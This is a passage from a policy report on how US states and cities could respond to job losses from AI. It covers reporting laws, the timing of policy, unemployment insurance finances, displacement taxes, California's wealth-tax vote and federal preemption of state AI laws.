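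RAISE US's funders have an interest in what it finds. They include Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI's foundation, which either develop AI or gain from its spread. The Next Web (2026) noted that two other backers, IBM and Workday, have cited AI in their job cuts. A company in that position might rather hear that training works than that it should pay more severance. RAISE US says no corporate money will fund its Policy Lab, which will study the pilots and make recommendations. This is a useful safeguard, though the companies will still help design some of the pilots.

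Maryland has separate plans for people who haven't yet started a career. In February, Governor Wes Moore announced internships for college seniors and recent graduates in fields including technology, life sciences and manufacturing, according to his office's *Governor Moore Announces New Workforce Partnership with RAISE US*. An internship is also half of the Year Up program, but Year Up screens and trains its participants first.

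In January 2026 the National Governors Association set up a working group with the nonprofit Center for Civic Futures and the consulting firm McKinsey. Advisers from 27 states and territories took part, and the association released the group's roadmap on December 8, as Egeland reported in *NGA Releases ‘AI and the Future of Work’ Roadmap* (2026). According to the association's *AI and the Future of Work Roundtable*, the advisers had described at an earlier meeting dashboards that track which occupations are exposed to AI, scholarships for short courses, and curricula that colleges write with companies. The roadmap gives new governors options, but each governor still has to choose among them and find the money.

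Part of the money could come from WIOA, which lets governors keep a share for statewide projects. Washington state used its share for job coaching and financial help for low-income people, and later wrote the program into law. According to the Federation of American Scientists, a 2025 survey by the governors' association found that 54% of states were spending some of this money on pilots.

None of the new efforts has published results for workers yet. RAISE US and the National Governors Association plan to share findings at a meeting in Washington on February 18–20, 2027, according to the association's *NGA, RAISE US Announce $1 Million Partnership to Promote States’ Efforts*. That is less than eight months after the launch, so the findings might cover how many people enrolled and perhaps how many finished a short course, but they can't show whether anyone's earnings rose for long.

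RAISE US has promised to judge its work by whether people find and keep good jobs. Job outcomes are a better measure than enrollment, but they can mislead without a comparison group. Jacobs and Canedy report that about 70% of recent WIOA participants had a job within a year of leaving the program, but nobody knows how many would have found one anyway. The new pilots could address this at little cost. When a course has more qualified applicants than places, as good ones usually do, a state can assign places by lottery and track both groups through wage records it already holds.

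## How long does a state or local response take?

New York's Department of Labor added a question about AI to layoff notices two months after Governor Hochul announced the plan. Researchers published the full results of Stockton's guaranteed income pilot five and a half years after the city announced it. Most responses take between two months and five and a half years. A government moves fastest when it can use something it already has, such as a form, a payment system or a legal power.

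A policy lag is the time between a problem appearing and a policy taking effect. The first stage, recognition, lasts until someone formally proposes a response. The decision stage lasts until the proposal becomes binding, and implementation lasts until the measure first applies to an employer or pays someone. The evidence stage follows and lasts until someone publishes results. The economist Milton Friedman made a similar division in 1948, when he warned that governments trying to steady the economy could act too late and make matters worse.

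### Months in each stage

For the three AI reporting measures in the table, recognition starts with ChatGPT's release on November 30, 2022. That date is debatable because few people can have lost jobs to AI so early, and some of the decline in young workers' hiring began before then. The last column therefore excludes recognition. Figures are in months, and most are rounded.

| Measure | Recognition | Decision | Implementation | Evidence | Proposal to evidence |
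|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York's checkbox | 25 | 0 | 2 | 11 (first-year count) | 13 |
| California's SB 951 | 38 | 8 | 3 | 12 (hiring report due) | 23 |
| New York's S8706-B, if Hochul signs it on December 31 | 37 | 12 | 2 | 4 (state summary due) | 18 |
| Stockton's pilot | No clear start | 0 | 16 | 25 (first-year results) or 50 (full results) | 41 or 66 |
| Pandemic Unemployment Assistance | Under 1 | 0.3 | 1.2 | 13 (federal audit) | 14 |

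Hochul announced the checkbox on January 14, 2025. Five weeks later, her labor department still had no timetable for it, according to K&L Gates' *New York Proposal to Protect Workers Displaced by Artificial Intelligence* (2025). But employers were using the new form in March. The change was quick because it was small. Bloomberg Law's *New York State Seeks Data on Layoffs Tied to AI* (2025) called it "minimal". Employers already had to file the form and the department already had staff to read it, so the change needed no vote and hardly any money.

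SB 951 took 240 days from introduction to signature. California generally makes a new bill wait about 30 days before a committee can hear it, and the California Senate's *Senate Daily Summary* (2026) listed March 5 as the earliest hearing date. The bill left the Senate on May 20, according to LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB951* (2026), and spent another 103 days in the Assembly. Newsom signed it 30 days later.

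Legislators used some of those months to improve the bill. In July an Assembly committee replaced a causation test that almost no layoff would have met. Passing a law quickly isn't much use if employers can't tell when it applies. Ohio's legislature put new layoff-notice rules into a 2025 law, HB 96. Bloomberg Government's *Layoff Surge Spurs Fresh Push to Update Federal, State WARN Acts* (2025) reported that the law's threshold was so confusingly worded that John Cernelich, an employment lawyer in Cleveland, could not tell whether employers' duties had grown.

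The New York legislature was quicker than California's. It passed S8706-B on June 4, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Moves Toward Mandate on Disclosing AI Impact in Hiring* (2026), five months after the bill's introduction. But a New York bill can then wait months before the legislature formally delivers it to the governor. The law firm Seyfarth (2026) warned that bills passed in June might not be decided until the end of December. Once Hochul asks for bills to be delivered, she can decide quickly. Clark reported that she dealt with 61 in about two weeks in November. Most of the delay therefore comes before she formally considers a bill, though her staff may use that time to negotiate changes.

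Thompson Coburn's *New York Legislature Passes AI Workforce Impact Disclosure Bill* gives March 1, 2027 as employers' first deadline, which a late signature would not change.

### Delays after the signature

Some laws take effect long after they are signed. New Jersey's governor signed the state's severance law in January 2020, but it didn't take effect until April 2023, 39 months later. Lawmakers had postponed it because the pandemic put employers under unusual strain. As a result, workers who lost their jobs in the mass layoffs of 2020, when severance would have helped most, couldn't use it.

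Updating computer systems can also delay a response. In May 2026 California's employment department told the Senate Committee on Appropriations that the necessary technology changes could make SB 951's starting date of January 1, 2027 "operationally infeasible". It estimated a one-time cost of $1.8 million and at least $400,000 a year afterward. The department was assessing a broader version of the bill, so it should find the date easier to meet under the signed law.

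Evidence about what happened to people takes the longest to produce. New York could publish its summary four months after employers' first deadline because it would only have to add up their estimates. Stockton had to pay people for a year and then analyze how the payments affected them. A legislature can learn from employers' estimates how many job losses companies attribute to AI, but not whether any policy helped the people who lost those jobs.

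SB 951 requires a report on hiring by January 1, 2028. If the report recommends that employers give notice when they permanently stop hiring for an occupation, the legislature would need to pass a new bill to require it. If that bill also took until September and went into effect the following January, the first notices would arrive in 2029, about three years after SB 951's sponsor first proposed them. The section requiring the report expires on January 1, 2029, according to the text on GovBuddy, so the department would not have to update its findings.

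For the AI measures, recognizing the problem has taken longer than any later stage. The first version of Brynjolfsson and colleagues' payroll study appeared in August 2025, nearly three years after the gap among young workers began to widen, and economists still dispute the cause. In July 2026 the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote that policymakers lacked reliable data on when and where AI was contributing to layoffs and hiring freezes. A state that waits for economists to agree could wait for years. Acting earlier means accepting that some measures will prove unnecessary, a small risk for a checkbox but a larger one for a new benefit.

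### The emergency of 2020

The pandemic tested how fast the American system can move when everyone agrees there is a problem. Senators introduced the CARES Act, a relief law, on March 19, 2020, and the president signed it on March 27. It created three large unemployment programs, which the states had to run:

- Federal Pandemic Unemployment Compensation added $600 a week to other unemployment benefits.
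- Pandemic Unemployment Assistance covered self-employed people, contractors and others who didn't normally qualify, including people with little work history.
- Pandemic Emergency Unemployment Compensation gave up to 13 more weeks to people who had used up their regular benefits.

Almost every state signed up within two days. But the U.S. Department of Labor Office of Inspector General's *COVID-19* (2021), an audit of how the states carried out the law, found that states took an average of 25 days to make their first payment of the $600 supplement, 38 days for the program for people who didn't normally qualify, and 50 days for the extra weeks of benefits. The times ranged from 3 to 111 days. These figures measure how long each state took to pay its first claimant, and most people waited longer.

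The auditors examined 12 states they considered high-risk. A state without a waiting week is normally supposed to make 87% of first payments within 21 days. Nine of the 12 missed that target for Pandemic Unemployment Assistance, and the other three could not supply data showing whether they had met it. The auditors cite a news report about one claimant who had lost a home and a car by the time the money came.

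Claims had risen to ten times their usual level within three weeks, which would have strained any system. State officials also complained that federal guidance was late and unclear. But old technology contributed to the delays too. The inspector general found a "clear correlation" between how modern a state's system was and how soon it paid, according to Nextgov's *Legacy tech hindered delivery of unemployment benefits during the pandemic, IG finds* (2021).

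The $600 supplement was probably fastest because states could add the same sum to every check. Pandemic Unemployment Assistance needed a new application, and staff had to assess people whose earnings no employer had reported. Why the 13 extra weeks took longest is less clear, but states may have left that program until last because few people had run out of regular benefits by April.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, estimated in *Unemployment Insurance* (2023) that criminals and other ineligible claimants fraudulently collected between $100 billion and $135 billion from April 2020 to May 2023, or 11% to 15% of all unemployment benefits. The Department of Labor objected that this was probably too high. States had identified only $5.3 billion in fraudulent overpayments and recovered $1.2 billion, about 1% of GAO's lower estimate.

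The rush was partly to blame. For most of 2020, applicants for Pandemic Unemployment Assistance could certify their own eligibility. Of the states that answered the inspector general's questions, 40% had skipped required checks against other records, such as employers' reports of new hires. Better technology can make payments both faster and safer, but a state still has to choose between paying quickly and checking properly when a freelancer has no payroll record.

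Job losses from AI are unlikely to increase claims tenfold in three weeks, so 2020 is a poor guide to the workload, but it is a much better guide to the difficulty of applying new eligibility rules. New Jersey's proposed benefits for workers displaced by AI would require staff to make a judgment they have never made before, and a benefit for freelancers or graduates would repeat the hardest part of Pandemic Unemployment Assistance.

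### Repairs since then

By July 2023 the Department of Labor had allocated about $1.4 billion to states for work including fraud prevention and recovery. Officials in several states told GAO they had sped up payments and bought software to verify claimants' identities. In 2022 California began EDDNext, a multiyear project to replace its benefit systems. New York scheduled its switch to a new system for November 2026, more than six years after the pandemic began.

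When GAO reported, the department had not fully carried out 16 of the 26 recommendations GAO had made since 2018. In June 2023 Congress cut hundreds of millions of dollars in help for the states as part of a deal on the federal debt ceiling, according to Route Fifty's *Pandemic unemployment insurance fraud could have cost $135B, says government watchdog* (2023). States can replace computer systems far more safely while claims are low, but legislators have the least reason to pay for the work then.

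### How fast is the problem moving?

The research organization Epoch AI combines many tests of AI systems into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In September 2026 it reported that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. *The Epoch Brief* of November 11, 2026 put the new record at 174, five points above the previous high. At 14 points a year, the best score would rise by about 27 points between SB 951's introduction and its hiring report, so the report will mostly describe the effects of systems that companies will have replaced by then.

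Businesses change more slowly than the technology. In the New York Fed's surveys, the share of service firms using AI rose from 40% in August 2025 to 61% in August 2026, but at the typical firm that had AI, only 17% of workers used it.

Job losses follow the adoption of AI more closely than they follow its test scores. A model that can process insurance claims doesn't displace anyone until an insurer buys it, connects it to company records and decides to employ fewer people. States therefore have more time to respond than the index alone would suggest.

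They don't have much more. If adoption grew evenly over that year, the share of firms using AI rose by 14 percentage points in eight months, the time California took to pass SB 951. The second step could also be faster than the first, because a company that already has the software, the contract and a few trained staff can extend AI use from 17% of its workers to half without repeating most of the preparation. A two-year wait for evidence may be tolerable while companies experiment, but not once they start reorganizing whole departments.

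### Cutting months from each stage

A state can recognize job losses sooner by using data it already collects. The Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland adds up WARN notices every month, and its October 2025 figure of just over 39,000 workers was available by early December, Bloomberg Government reported. The notices are supposed to arrive before the layoffs, so they could give officials advance warning, though it may be short. In Alabama, most employers that gave notice of large layoffs or closures since 1998 gave less than the required 60 days.

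Legislatures can save time by delegating some decisions. If the first reports under S8706-B left out something important, New York's labor department could change its forms in a few months, as it did with the checkbox, instead of waiting for another statute. Delegation works better for choosing the questions on a form than for setting payments, because lawmakers have good reasons to keep control of who gets public money and how much.

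They can still decide in advance when a benefit should start. Under the Extended Benefits program, every state must provide extra weeks when its insured unemployment rate, meaning regular claimants as a share of covered jobs, averages at least 5% over 13 weeks and is at least 120% of its average in the same weeks of the previous two years. States can also adopt a second trigger, which applies when the total unemployment rate averages at least 6.5% over three months and is at least 110% of its level in the same months of either of the previous two years. At 8%, the extension grows from 13 weeks to 20.

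An automatic rule can still respond late if it relies on old data. Florida sets the length of regular unemployment benefits for each calendar year using its average unemployment rate from the previous July to September. People who lost their jobs there in April 2020 could get only 12 weeks of regular benefits, because unemployment had been low the previous summer.

### When the losses are in one occupation

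Even a trigger with current data can miss a severe loss that falls on a small group. Imagine a state with a labor force of 10 million, an unemployment rate of 4.5%, and 200,000 employed customer-service agents, or 2% of the labor force. Over a year, AI eliminates 30% of the agents' jobs, and none of the 60,000 who lose their jobs finds other work.

With three in ten agents out of work, the state's unemployment rate rises by 2% × 30%, or 0.6 percentage points, to 5.1%, well short of the 6.5% threshold. Even if every agent in the state lost their job and stayed unemployed, the rate would only just reach 6.5%.

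The insured unemployment rate would work no better as a trigger. It would rise by well under one point in this example. Because it counts only people on regular benefits, it would start to fall once the first agents had used up their 26 weeks, which is when they would need the extension.

A more sensitive trigger would depend on the change in unemployment instead of its level. The economist Claudia Sahm proposed in 2019 that the federal government send people money automatically when the three-month average of the national unemployment rate rose half a percentage point above its low of the previous 12 months. If the imaginary state used the same rule and the layoffs were evenly spaced, payments would begin in about the eleventh month. If half the agents found work, unemployment would rise by only 0.3 points and payments would never begin. An ordinary slump in construction could also trigger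 the payments, which would go to people in every occupation.

Unemployment claims sorted by occupation would give a much clearer signal. If customer-service agents in this state normally file 2,000 new claims a month and the layoffs add 5,000, the total would be 7,000, or 3.5 times the usual number. If a rule triggered help once an occupation's claims had stayed at least double their normal level for three months, help would start in the fourth month. No worker or employer would have to prove that AI caused the layoffs.

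In a small state, one closure could double the claims from an occupation, so the rule should also require a minimum number of claims. It also depends on states recording occupations consistently, which not all of them do well. If the jobs are gone for good, longer benefits alone may not be the right response. The trigger could instead pay for extra job center staff and approved courses for people from that occupation, with longer benefits for those who enroll.

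The rule would not take effect if the same 60,000 jobs disappeared over three years. The layoffs would add about 1,700 claims a month, and the total would reach only 1.8 times its normal level. A lower threshold would detect this slower decline but cause more false alarms.

If employers shrank these teams by leaving vacancies empty, claims would not rise, so no claims threshold would help. A trigger for that kind of loss would have to measure hiring. State colleges could give the labor department a list of each year's graduates, and the department could check how many appeared in employers' wage reports for October to December. Those reports are generally due by the end of January, so officials could compare a class with earlier ones about nine months after it graduated in May. If the share with jobs had fallen by more than a set amount, the state could automatically pay for more internships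 for that class.

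## Can states and cities afford a large response?

An automatic trigger can start help on time only if the state can pay for it. California could probably afford $1,000 a month for 1% of its workers, which would cost about $2.2 billion a year. Paying 10% would cost nearly $22 billion, and the state would be most likely to need a program of that size when its revenue was falling. The federal government can borrow then, but most states can't borrow for everyday spending.

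### What balanced-budget rules forbid

No law requires Congress to balance the federal budget. In 2020 the federal government ran a deficit of about $3.1 trillion, which let it add $600 a week to unemployment benefits while tax receipts were weak. Almost every state has a balanced-budget rule, and Vermont is usually cited as the exception. Some states require only that the governor propose a balanced budget, while the strictest don't let a deficit carry over into the next year. The rules generally cover the operating budget, which pays for schools, health care and salaries, so states can still borrow to build roads.

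California voters added a balanced-budget rule to the state constitution in 2004. The legislature can't pass a budget that spends more than the state expects to have, including its reserves, and the state can't issue long-term bonds to cover a deficit. A deficit forecast for a future year is therefore a gap that lawmakers will have to close before they pass that year's budget.

In *State Responses to Fiscal Crises* (1994), the economist James Poterba found that states with strict budget rules cut spending by about $44 in response to an unexpected deficit of $100, while states with weak rules cut it by about $17. These cuts tend to come when private employers are also cutting jobs. Canadian provinces have more freedom to run deficits. Ontario regularly does, so it could borrow to support displaced workers.

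### Fewer taxpayers and more claims

A layoff reduces a state's tax receipts and adds to its spending on unemployment benefits. Suppose the programmer on $120,000 from the earlier examples is single, lives in California and is out of work for a year. The state loses roughly $7,000 in income tax, and the programmer can collect up to $11,700 in unemployment benefits, which California doesn't tax. For the customer-service agent on $42,000, the benefits come to about $10,500, but the lost income tax is only about $700. Replacing well-paid office workers therefore reduces tax receipts much more than replacing the same number of call-center staff.

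The two losses affect different accounts. Unemployment benefits come from a separate fund that employers pay into. The lost income tax reduces the General Fund, the state's main account for everyday spending. The General Fund also pays for part of Medi-Cal, the public health insurance that some people will need once they lose coverage from an employer.

### California's $21 billion unemployment debt

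States are supposed to build up their unemployment funds in good years and draw on them in recessions. Federal officials recommend that a state hold enough to pay a year of benefits at the average cost of its three most expensive recent years. On January 1, 2026, 18 states met that standard, compared with 31 at the start of 2020, according to the U.S. Department of Labor's *State Unemployment Insurance Trust Fund Solvency Report 2026*. California last met it in 1990.

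California's fund is short of money even without a recession. The state taxes only the first $7,000 of each worker's yearly pay, and the highest rate is 6.2%, so an employer pays at most $434 a year for the programmer. One full claim of $11,700 equals 27 years of tax at that rate. Employers have been on the highest tax schedule since 2004, and the Employment Development Department expected to collect about $5 billion in 2025. It paid out $5.1 billion in the first nine months of that year, a pace of about $6.8 billion a year, according to its *Quick Statistics*.

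A state whose unemployment insurance fund runs out of money can borrow from the federal government to keep paying benefits, despite the usual limits on state borrowing, but this is expensive. California began borrowing in 2020 and owed $21.4 billion at the start of 2026. Of the 22 states that borrowed during the pandemic, it is the only one that hasn't repaid, according to CalTax's *UI Fund Debt Projected to Reach $22 Billion* (2026). Many other states used federal relief money to reduce or clear their loans. CalTax, a taxpayers' lobby, blames the legislature and Governor Newsom for choosing not to repay. In May 2026, a Republican senator proposed that California repay at least $5 billion a year from the General Fund, and Democrats set the proposal aside.

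Federal law doesn't let a state use its unemployment fund to pay the interest on its loan, so California pays it from the General Fund. The California Department of Finance estimated the interest for 2026–27 at $668 million. That would be enough to pay more than 55,000 people $1,000 a month for a year.

Employers repay the loan itself, whether or not they have laid anyone off. Once a state has owed money for long enough, the federal government reduces the credit that employers get against federal unemployment tax. The reduction grows by 0.3 percentage points a year, or $21 per worker. For 2025, California employers owed up to $126 per employee instead of the usual $42, according to Bloomberg Tax's *California, Virgin Islands Get 2025 FUTA Credit Reduction* (2025). For 2026 they faced $147. An additional charge could raise this to $413 unless California got a waiver, according to Coniglio's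 *California and Virgin Islands May Face Credit Reduction for 2026* (2026).

Unemployment insurance taxes are poorly suited to paying for job losses from AI. Employers pay them per worker, so a company that replaces half its staff with software will pay tax on half as many people. Its state tax rate may rise because its former workers have claimed benefits, but only up to the state's maximum.

If 5% of California's 18 million workers lost their jobs over a year, and each drew 26 weeks of benefits at the September 2025 average of $377 a week, the extra claims would cost $8.8 billion. That is more than the state's unemployment fund collects from the state tax in a year. California could borrow again to pay the claims, but it could hardly raise its $450 maximum weekly benefit at the same time. New York raised its maximum after repaying its loan.

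### $1,000 a month for displaced Californians

A state program of cash payments would be separate from unemployment insurance, so the money would probably have to come from the General Fund. The table shows the yearly cost of paying $1,000 a month, the amount in OpenResearch's trial, to different shares of California's 18 million workers. It compares each cost with the $248.3 billion in the governor's January 2026 budget, reported in CapRadio's *California's budget projections rely heavily on a continued AI boom* (2026).

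| Share of workers | People paid | Yearly cost | Share of General Fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 180,000 | $2.16 billion | 0.9% |
| 5% | 900,000 | $10.8 billion | 4.3% |
| 10% | 1.8 million | $21.6 billion | 8.7% |

The figures are based on the same number of people receiving payments all year, and they leave out the cost of running the program and lost income tax. The state would lose another $0.6 billion a year in income tax if the 900,000 people in the middle row were all customer-service agents, or $6.3 billion if they all earned as much as the programmer.

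None of these costs looks impossible as a share of the General Fund, but lawmakers have already committed all of that money and more. *The 2027-28 Budget* (Legislative Analyst's Office, 2026), a November forecast from the legislature's nonpartisan advisers, projects a deficit of $2 billion at the end of 2027–28. Paying 1% of workers would roughly double that deficit. *Becerra faces $2 billion budget deficit as potential AI bust looms* (Yu, 2026) reports that the deficit could reach $15 billion a year by 2028–29. Gabriel Petek, who heads the office, told Yu that closing a gap of that size would mean scrapping essentially every expansion of services since 2019–20, or passing a new tax bigger than the state's existing income tax on top earners. Paying 5% of workers would widen that gap by more than two-thirds.

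If the stock market crashes in 2027, the office expects deficits of up to $35 billion a year. The state's reserves and limited ability to borrow would not cover them, so lawmakers would almost certainly have to make large cuts or raise taxes within a couple of years. A program started in a good year would then compete with schools and health care for money just as more people needed the program.

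Local governments can afford even less. Cook County has roughly 2.5 million workers, and paying $1,000 a month to 1% of them would cost $300 million a year, 24 times its new budget for guaranteed income. A city or county can run a pilot or help the staff of one closed office, but it can't afford to insure its whole workforce.

### If AI makes the state richer

AI could raise tax revenue that helps support the people whose jobs it eliminates. California has already seen some of this revenue. Its income tax depends heavily on the investment gains and stock pay of people with high incomes, and enthusiasm for AI has driven up share prices. Over the last three fiscal years, income tax collections grew at twice their historical rate, according to the Legislative Analyst's Office. In May 2026, the State of California's *May Revision — 2026-27* (2026) raised the revenue forecast for the three largest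 taxes by $16.5 billion over three years, mostly because of a jump in capital gains. If the state could spend the whole increase on payments to workers, it could give 5% of them $1,000 a month for about a year and a half, but the state constitution reserves much of any new revenue for schools and savings.

California's Legislative Analyst's Office thinks the boom is probably a bubble. In its *2026-27 May Revision Initial Comments* (2026), it warned that a repeat of the dot-com crash could cost the state $100 billion in revenue. Its forecasts have been too low so far. Its November 2025 revenue forecast was about $36 billion below the governor's estimate two months later, and by May receipts had exceeded even the governor's figure. That record is a reason to doubt the office's timing, but committing the revenue to a permanent program is still just as risky.

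How far the gains offset the losses depends on why share prices rise or fall. If AI replaces many workers profitably, share prices could stay high while people lose their jobs, and California's tax receipts would hold up when the state needed them. If AI disappoints investors, fewer people may lose their jobs to it, but a crash could cause an ordinary recession and leave the state with unemployment claims to pay and no windfall. California would fare worst if AI replaced its workers but competition turned the savings into lower prices, or the profits went to shareholders outside the state.

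Even if replacing workers with AI raises a company's profit, the state doesn't automatically recover the tax it loses on their wages. Suppose a company replaces a programmer in California and the whole $120,000 salary becomes profit. California taxes corporate profit at 8.84%, but only on the share of profit that matches the company's share of sales in the state. If the company makes 12% of its sales there, the state collects about $1,270, compared with the $7,000 in income tax the programmer used to pay. The state collects more if the company's stock rises and owners who live in California sell at a gain.

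Many of those owners live in California, which is home to several of the largest AI companies. The offset is likely to be much weaker in Ohio or Mississippi. Florida has no personal income tax, so it would neither lose income tax revenue from layoffs nor collect any from stock market gains. The Alaska dividend shows that a state can turn a windfall into regular payments, but Alaska built its fund over decades from oil that companies couldn't move to another state.

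### Taxes on replacing workers, and a credit for keeping them

Some lawmakers would rather charge employers that save money by cutting jobs. According to MultiState, New York's A3719 would have taxed employers that displaced workers because of AI. Mississippi's HB 1810 would have charged employers with more than 50 staff up to $10,000 for each displaced position. Neither bill made much progress in 2026.

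At Mississippi's maximum rate, a single $10,000 charge would pay one displaced worker $1,000 a month for ten months. The tax probably wouldn't save many jobs, because an employer that replaced a customer-service agent paid $42,000 a year could recover the charge within months, unless the AI system cost nearly as much as the agent. The tax would matter more where the saving was small. An employer that saved only $5,000 a year would need two years to recover the charge. Society also gains least from replacing workers in these cases, which is the best argument for the tax as a deterrent.

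State Senator Michelle Hinchey, who sponsored New York's AI reporting bill, originally also wanted to tax companies for displacing workers. Her 2025 version would have used the money to help cover the gap left by lost jobs. She dropped the tax because people kept asking where the money would go and "we didn't have a clean enough answer", as she explained in National Law Review's *New York Bill Could Create the Nation's First System* (2026). Oliver Roberts, a lawyer who worked with her on the revisions, objected to the tax because he thought companies shouldn't be penalized for adopting technology that makes them more productive.

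Hinchey's practical difficulty is deciding where the money should go. Paying it to displaced workers would require the state to identify each of them, and putting it into general revenue would let lawmakers spend it on anything. A special account would avoid both problems, but its income would be unpredictable and would stop when the layoffs did, even if workers on two-year courses still needed support. New Jersey's proposed AI Displacement Account would still receive money after layoffs stopped because it would take a share of existing training funds, but this would leave less for other displaced workers.

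New Jersey's bill also includes a tax credit of up to $750,000 for employers that adopt AI but keep their number of workers steady. Companies have reason to prefer this to a tax, and it would be easier to administer because officials can count employees without asking why anyone left. But the state would pay many employers for doing what they had already planned. A growing company would qualify without changing anything, and if only the headcount mattered, an employer could replace ten programmers with ten part-time clerks. If 37 employers claimed the maximum, the credit would cost about $28 million, roughly what the displacement account would receive in a year.

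### What is a displaced position?

A tax on displacement requires an exact count of displaced positions, which has been hard to get under the reporting laws. At $10,000 a position, the insurer that laid off 60 claims processors could owe nothing, $300,000 or $600,000, depending on how large a part AI must play in a layoff for the tax to apply. This uncertainty is a problem for researchers when the count is only reported, but it would lead to lawsuits if a tax depended on it.

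David Kertai of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that favors new technology, argued in the National Law Review article that most AI tools make workers more productive instead of directly replacing them. Kertai considers replacing support agents with chatbots one of the few clear cases of replacement. Kertai was objecting to the reporting bill, but the objection applies more strongly to a tax, because an inconsistent definition would make two companies owe different amounts for the same decision.

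If a tax depended on employers reporting AI's role in layoffs, they would have more reason to deny it than they do on a layoff notice, where admitting it costs them no money. A tax based on the answers to the checkbox on New York's layoff notices would have raised nothing in the checkbox's first year.

AI can displace workers without any employer replacing its own staff. Suppose a new insurer opens with 40 employees, uses AI to process its claims, and takes customers from an older company that then lays off 60 people. The new insurer has never employed a claims processor, so it has no displaced positions to report, and the older one may not use AI. A tax on displaced positions could therefore miss both, and it would give new companies an advantage over established ones.

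With broader taxes, a state doesn't have to determine whether AI caused a job loss. California could double the wages it taxes for unemployment insurance, from $7,000 to $14,000 per worker, and collect several billion dollars more a year. But this would cost employers up to $434 more for each worker they kept, about 1% of the customer-service agent's pay, which would slightly increase their incentive to replace workers with software. A higher tax on profits wouldn't depend on how many people a company employed, though it would also fall on companies that had never replaced workers with software.

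### The vote on California's billionaire tax

In November 2026, California voters rejected a much larger source of money. Proposition 40 would have charged billionaires a one-time tax of 5% of their net worth, mostly to pay for health care. It was not directly about job losses from AI, though many of the people it targeted had made their fortunes in technology. When the Associated Press called the result, 52.9% of the votes counted so far were against it, according to Newsweek's *California voters reject billionaire tax, exposing democratic divide* (2026).

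California voters also narrowly approved Proposition 42, which bans new state taxes on personal property, including financial assets. Political Wire's *California Voters Pass Ban On Wealth Taxes* (2026) reports that the measure led by 2.6 percentage points, with an estimated 96% of votes counted, when the Associated Press reported that it was set to pass. California can still tax income, but it would now have to amend its constitution before it could tax wealth to support displaced workers. At the same election, voters approved Proposition 3, which made the higher income-tax rates on top earners permanent, so the results don't show a general refusal to tax the rich. The results are also an imperfect guide to opinion on wealth taxes, because opponents of Proposition 40 raised about ten times as much as supporters, and the main opposition committee raised more than $333 million.

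Much of the campaign was about whether billionaires would leave. Newsweek describes two estimates of how much the tax could raise. A paper co-written by one of the measure's drafters estimated about $100 billion. A paper from the Hoover Institution, a conservative-leaning research center at Stanford, estimated about $30 billion, partly because nearly 30% of the wealth had already left the state. After subtracting the future income tax lost when billionaires moved away, the Hoover paper concluded that California would lose $38.9 billion overall.

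The Hoover result implies that the state would lose about $69 billion in income tax over time. According to the drafter's paper, all of California's billionaires pay about $3.2 billion a year in income tax, so $69 billion would be more than 21 years of their payments. The two papers must differ greatly on how much income tax billionaires pay, as well as on how many would leave. The Legislative Analyst's Office expected the tax to raise tens of billions of dollars and possibly reduce income tax by less than $1 billion a year, which is closer to the drafter's view of the losses.

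### How often do taxpayers and companies move?

Some billionaires did leave California. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, started moving out before January 1, 2026, the date that determined who would owe the tax. Mark Zuckerberg agreed to stay for eight years in a deal with Meta that would have helped him pay it. A few people's decisions can greatly affect the revenue from a tax on about 200 fortunes, but they are weak evidence of how ordinary high earners would respond to a smaller tax.

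Most people with high incomes stay where they are. In *Millionaire Migration and Taxation of the Elite* (2016), Cristobal Young and colleagues used federal tax records for everyone who reported an income of at least $1 million between 1999 and 2011. About 2.4% of them moved to another state each year, compared with 2.9% of the whole population. These high earners often own a local business or depend on local clients, which makes it harder to move.

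A small number of moves can still cost a state a lot of revenue. Joshua Rauh and Ryan Shyu found in *Behavioral Responses to State Income Taxation of High Earners* (2019) that after California raised income tax on high earners in 2012, an additional 0.8% of those in the new top bracket left the following year. Those who stayed also reported less income than expected. Together, these responses eliminated about 45% of the revenue the increase should have raised. The state still came out ahead, but a budget that ignored these responses would have greatly overestimated the new revenue.

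Companies rarely move out of state either. Jed Kolko of the Public Policy Institute of California found in *Business Relocation and Homegrown Jobs* (2010) that between 1992 and 2006 California lost about 9,000 more jobs a year to businesses moving out than it gained from businesses moving in, or about 0.05% of its jobs. But a company can also avoid a state's taxes without moving, by opening its next office elsewhere. Using census records on companies with sites in several states, Xavier Giroud and Joshua Rauh found in *State Taxation and the Reallocation of Business Activity* (2019) that companies reduced employment in states that raised corporate taxes, and that about half of the reduction reflected jobs shifting to other states.

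A tax on displaced positions could be especially easy to avoid in this way, because the work AI can do is often work people can do remotely. A Mississippi company that expected to automate its call center in two years could hire its next agents in Alabama and later eliminate those jobs without owing Mississippi anything. Mississippi would then have lost jobs because of the tax before AI replaced anyone.

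Proposition 40 was designed to prevent avoidance by taxing anyone who had lived in California on a date before the vote. A state could similarly base a displacement tax on how many people a company employed there the year before the law passed. This works best for a one-time tax, because companies and taxpayers can plan ahead to avoid the next one. California may no longer have this option, since Proposition 42 also bans most retroactive taxes.

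A tax on profits is harder to escape in a state like California, which taxes companies based on where they make their sales. Moving 500 jobs to Nevada doesn't reduce a company's sales to Californians. Newsom, who opposed Proposition 40, has called for a federal minimum tax on people worth at least $100 million, which they couldn't avoid by moving to another state.

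## What can courts and higher levels of government block?

Courts and higher levels of government can block a state or city program even after it has been funded. Valid federal law overrides conflicting state law, and a state legislature can usually override its cities. The Trump administration has campaigned against state AI laws for a year, but it does not appear to have overturned any measure on job losses. States have done more to block their own cities and counties. At least four states forbid local guaranteed income programs, and the Texas Supreme Court halted a large one the day before its first payments were due.

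### The order against state AI laws

President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), on December 11, 2025. It calls for a "minimally burdensome national standard" in place of 50 different state ones. An executive order can't override a state law by itself. Only Congress, or an agency using powers that Congress gave it, can do that.

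The order therefore relies on lawsuits and federal money. It directed the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws. It gave the Commerce Department 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" state AI laws, and states with laws on the list would become ineligible for part of the federal broadband program. Other agencies had to consider whether they could make discretionary grants conditional on a state not passing such laws or, if it already had them, agreeing not to enforce them.

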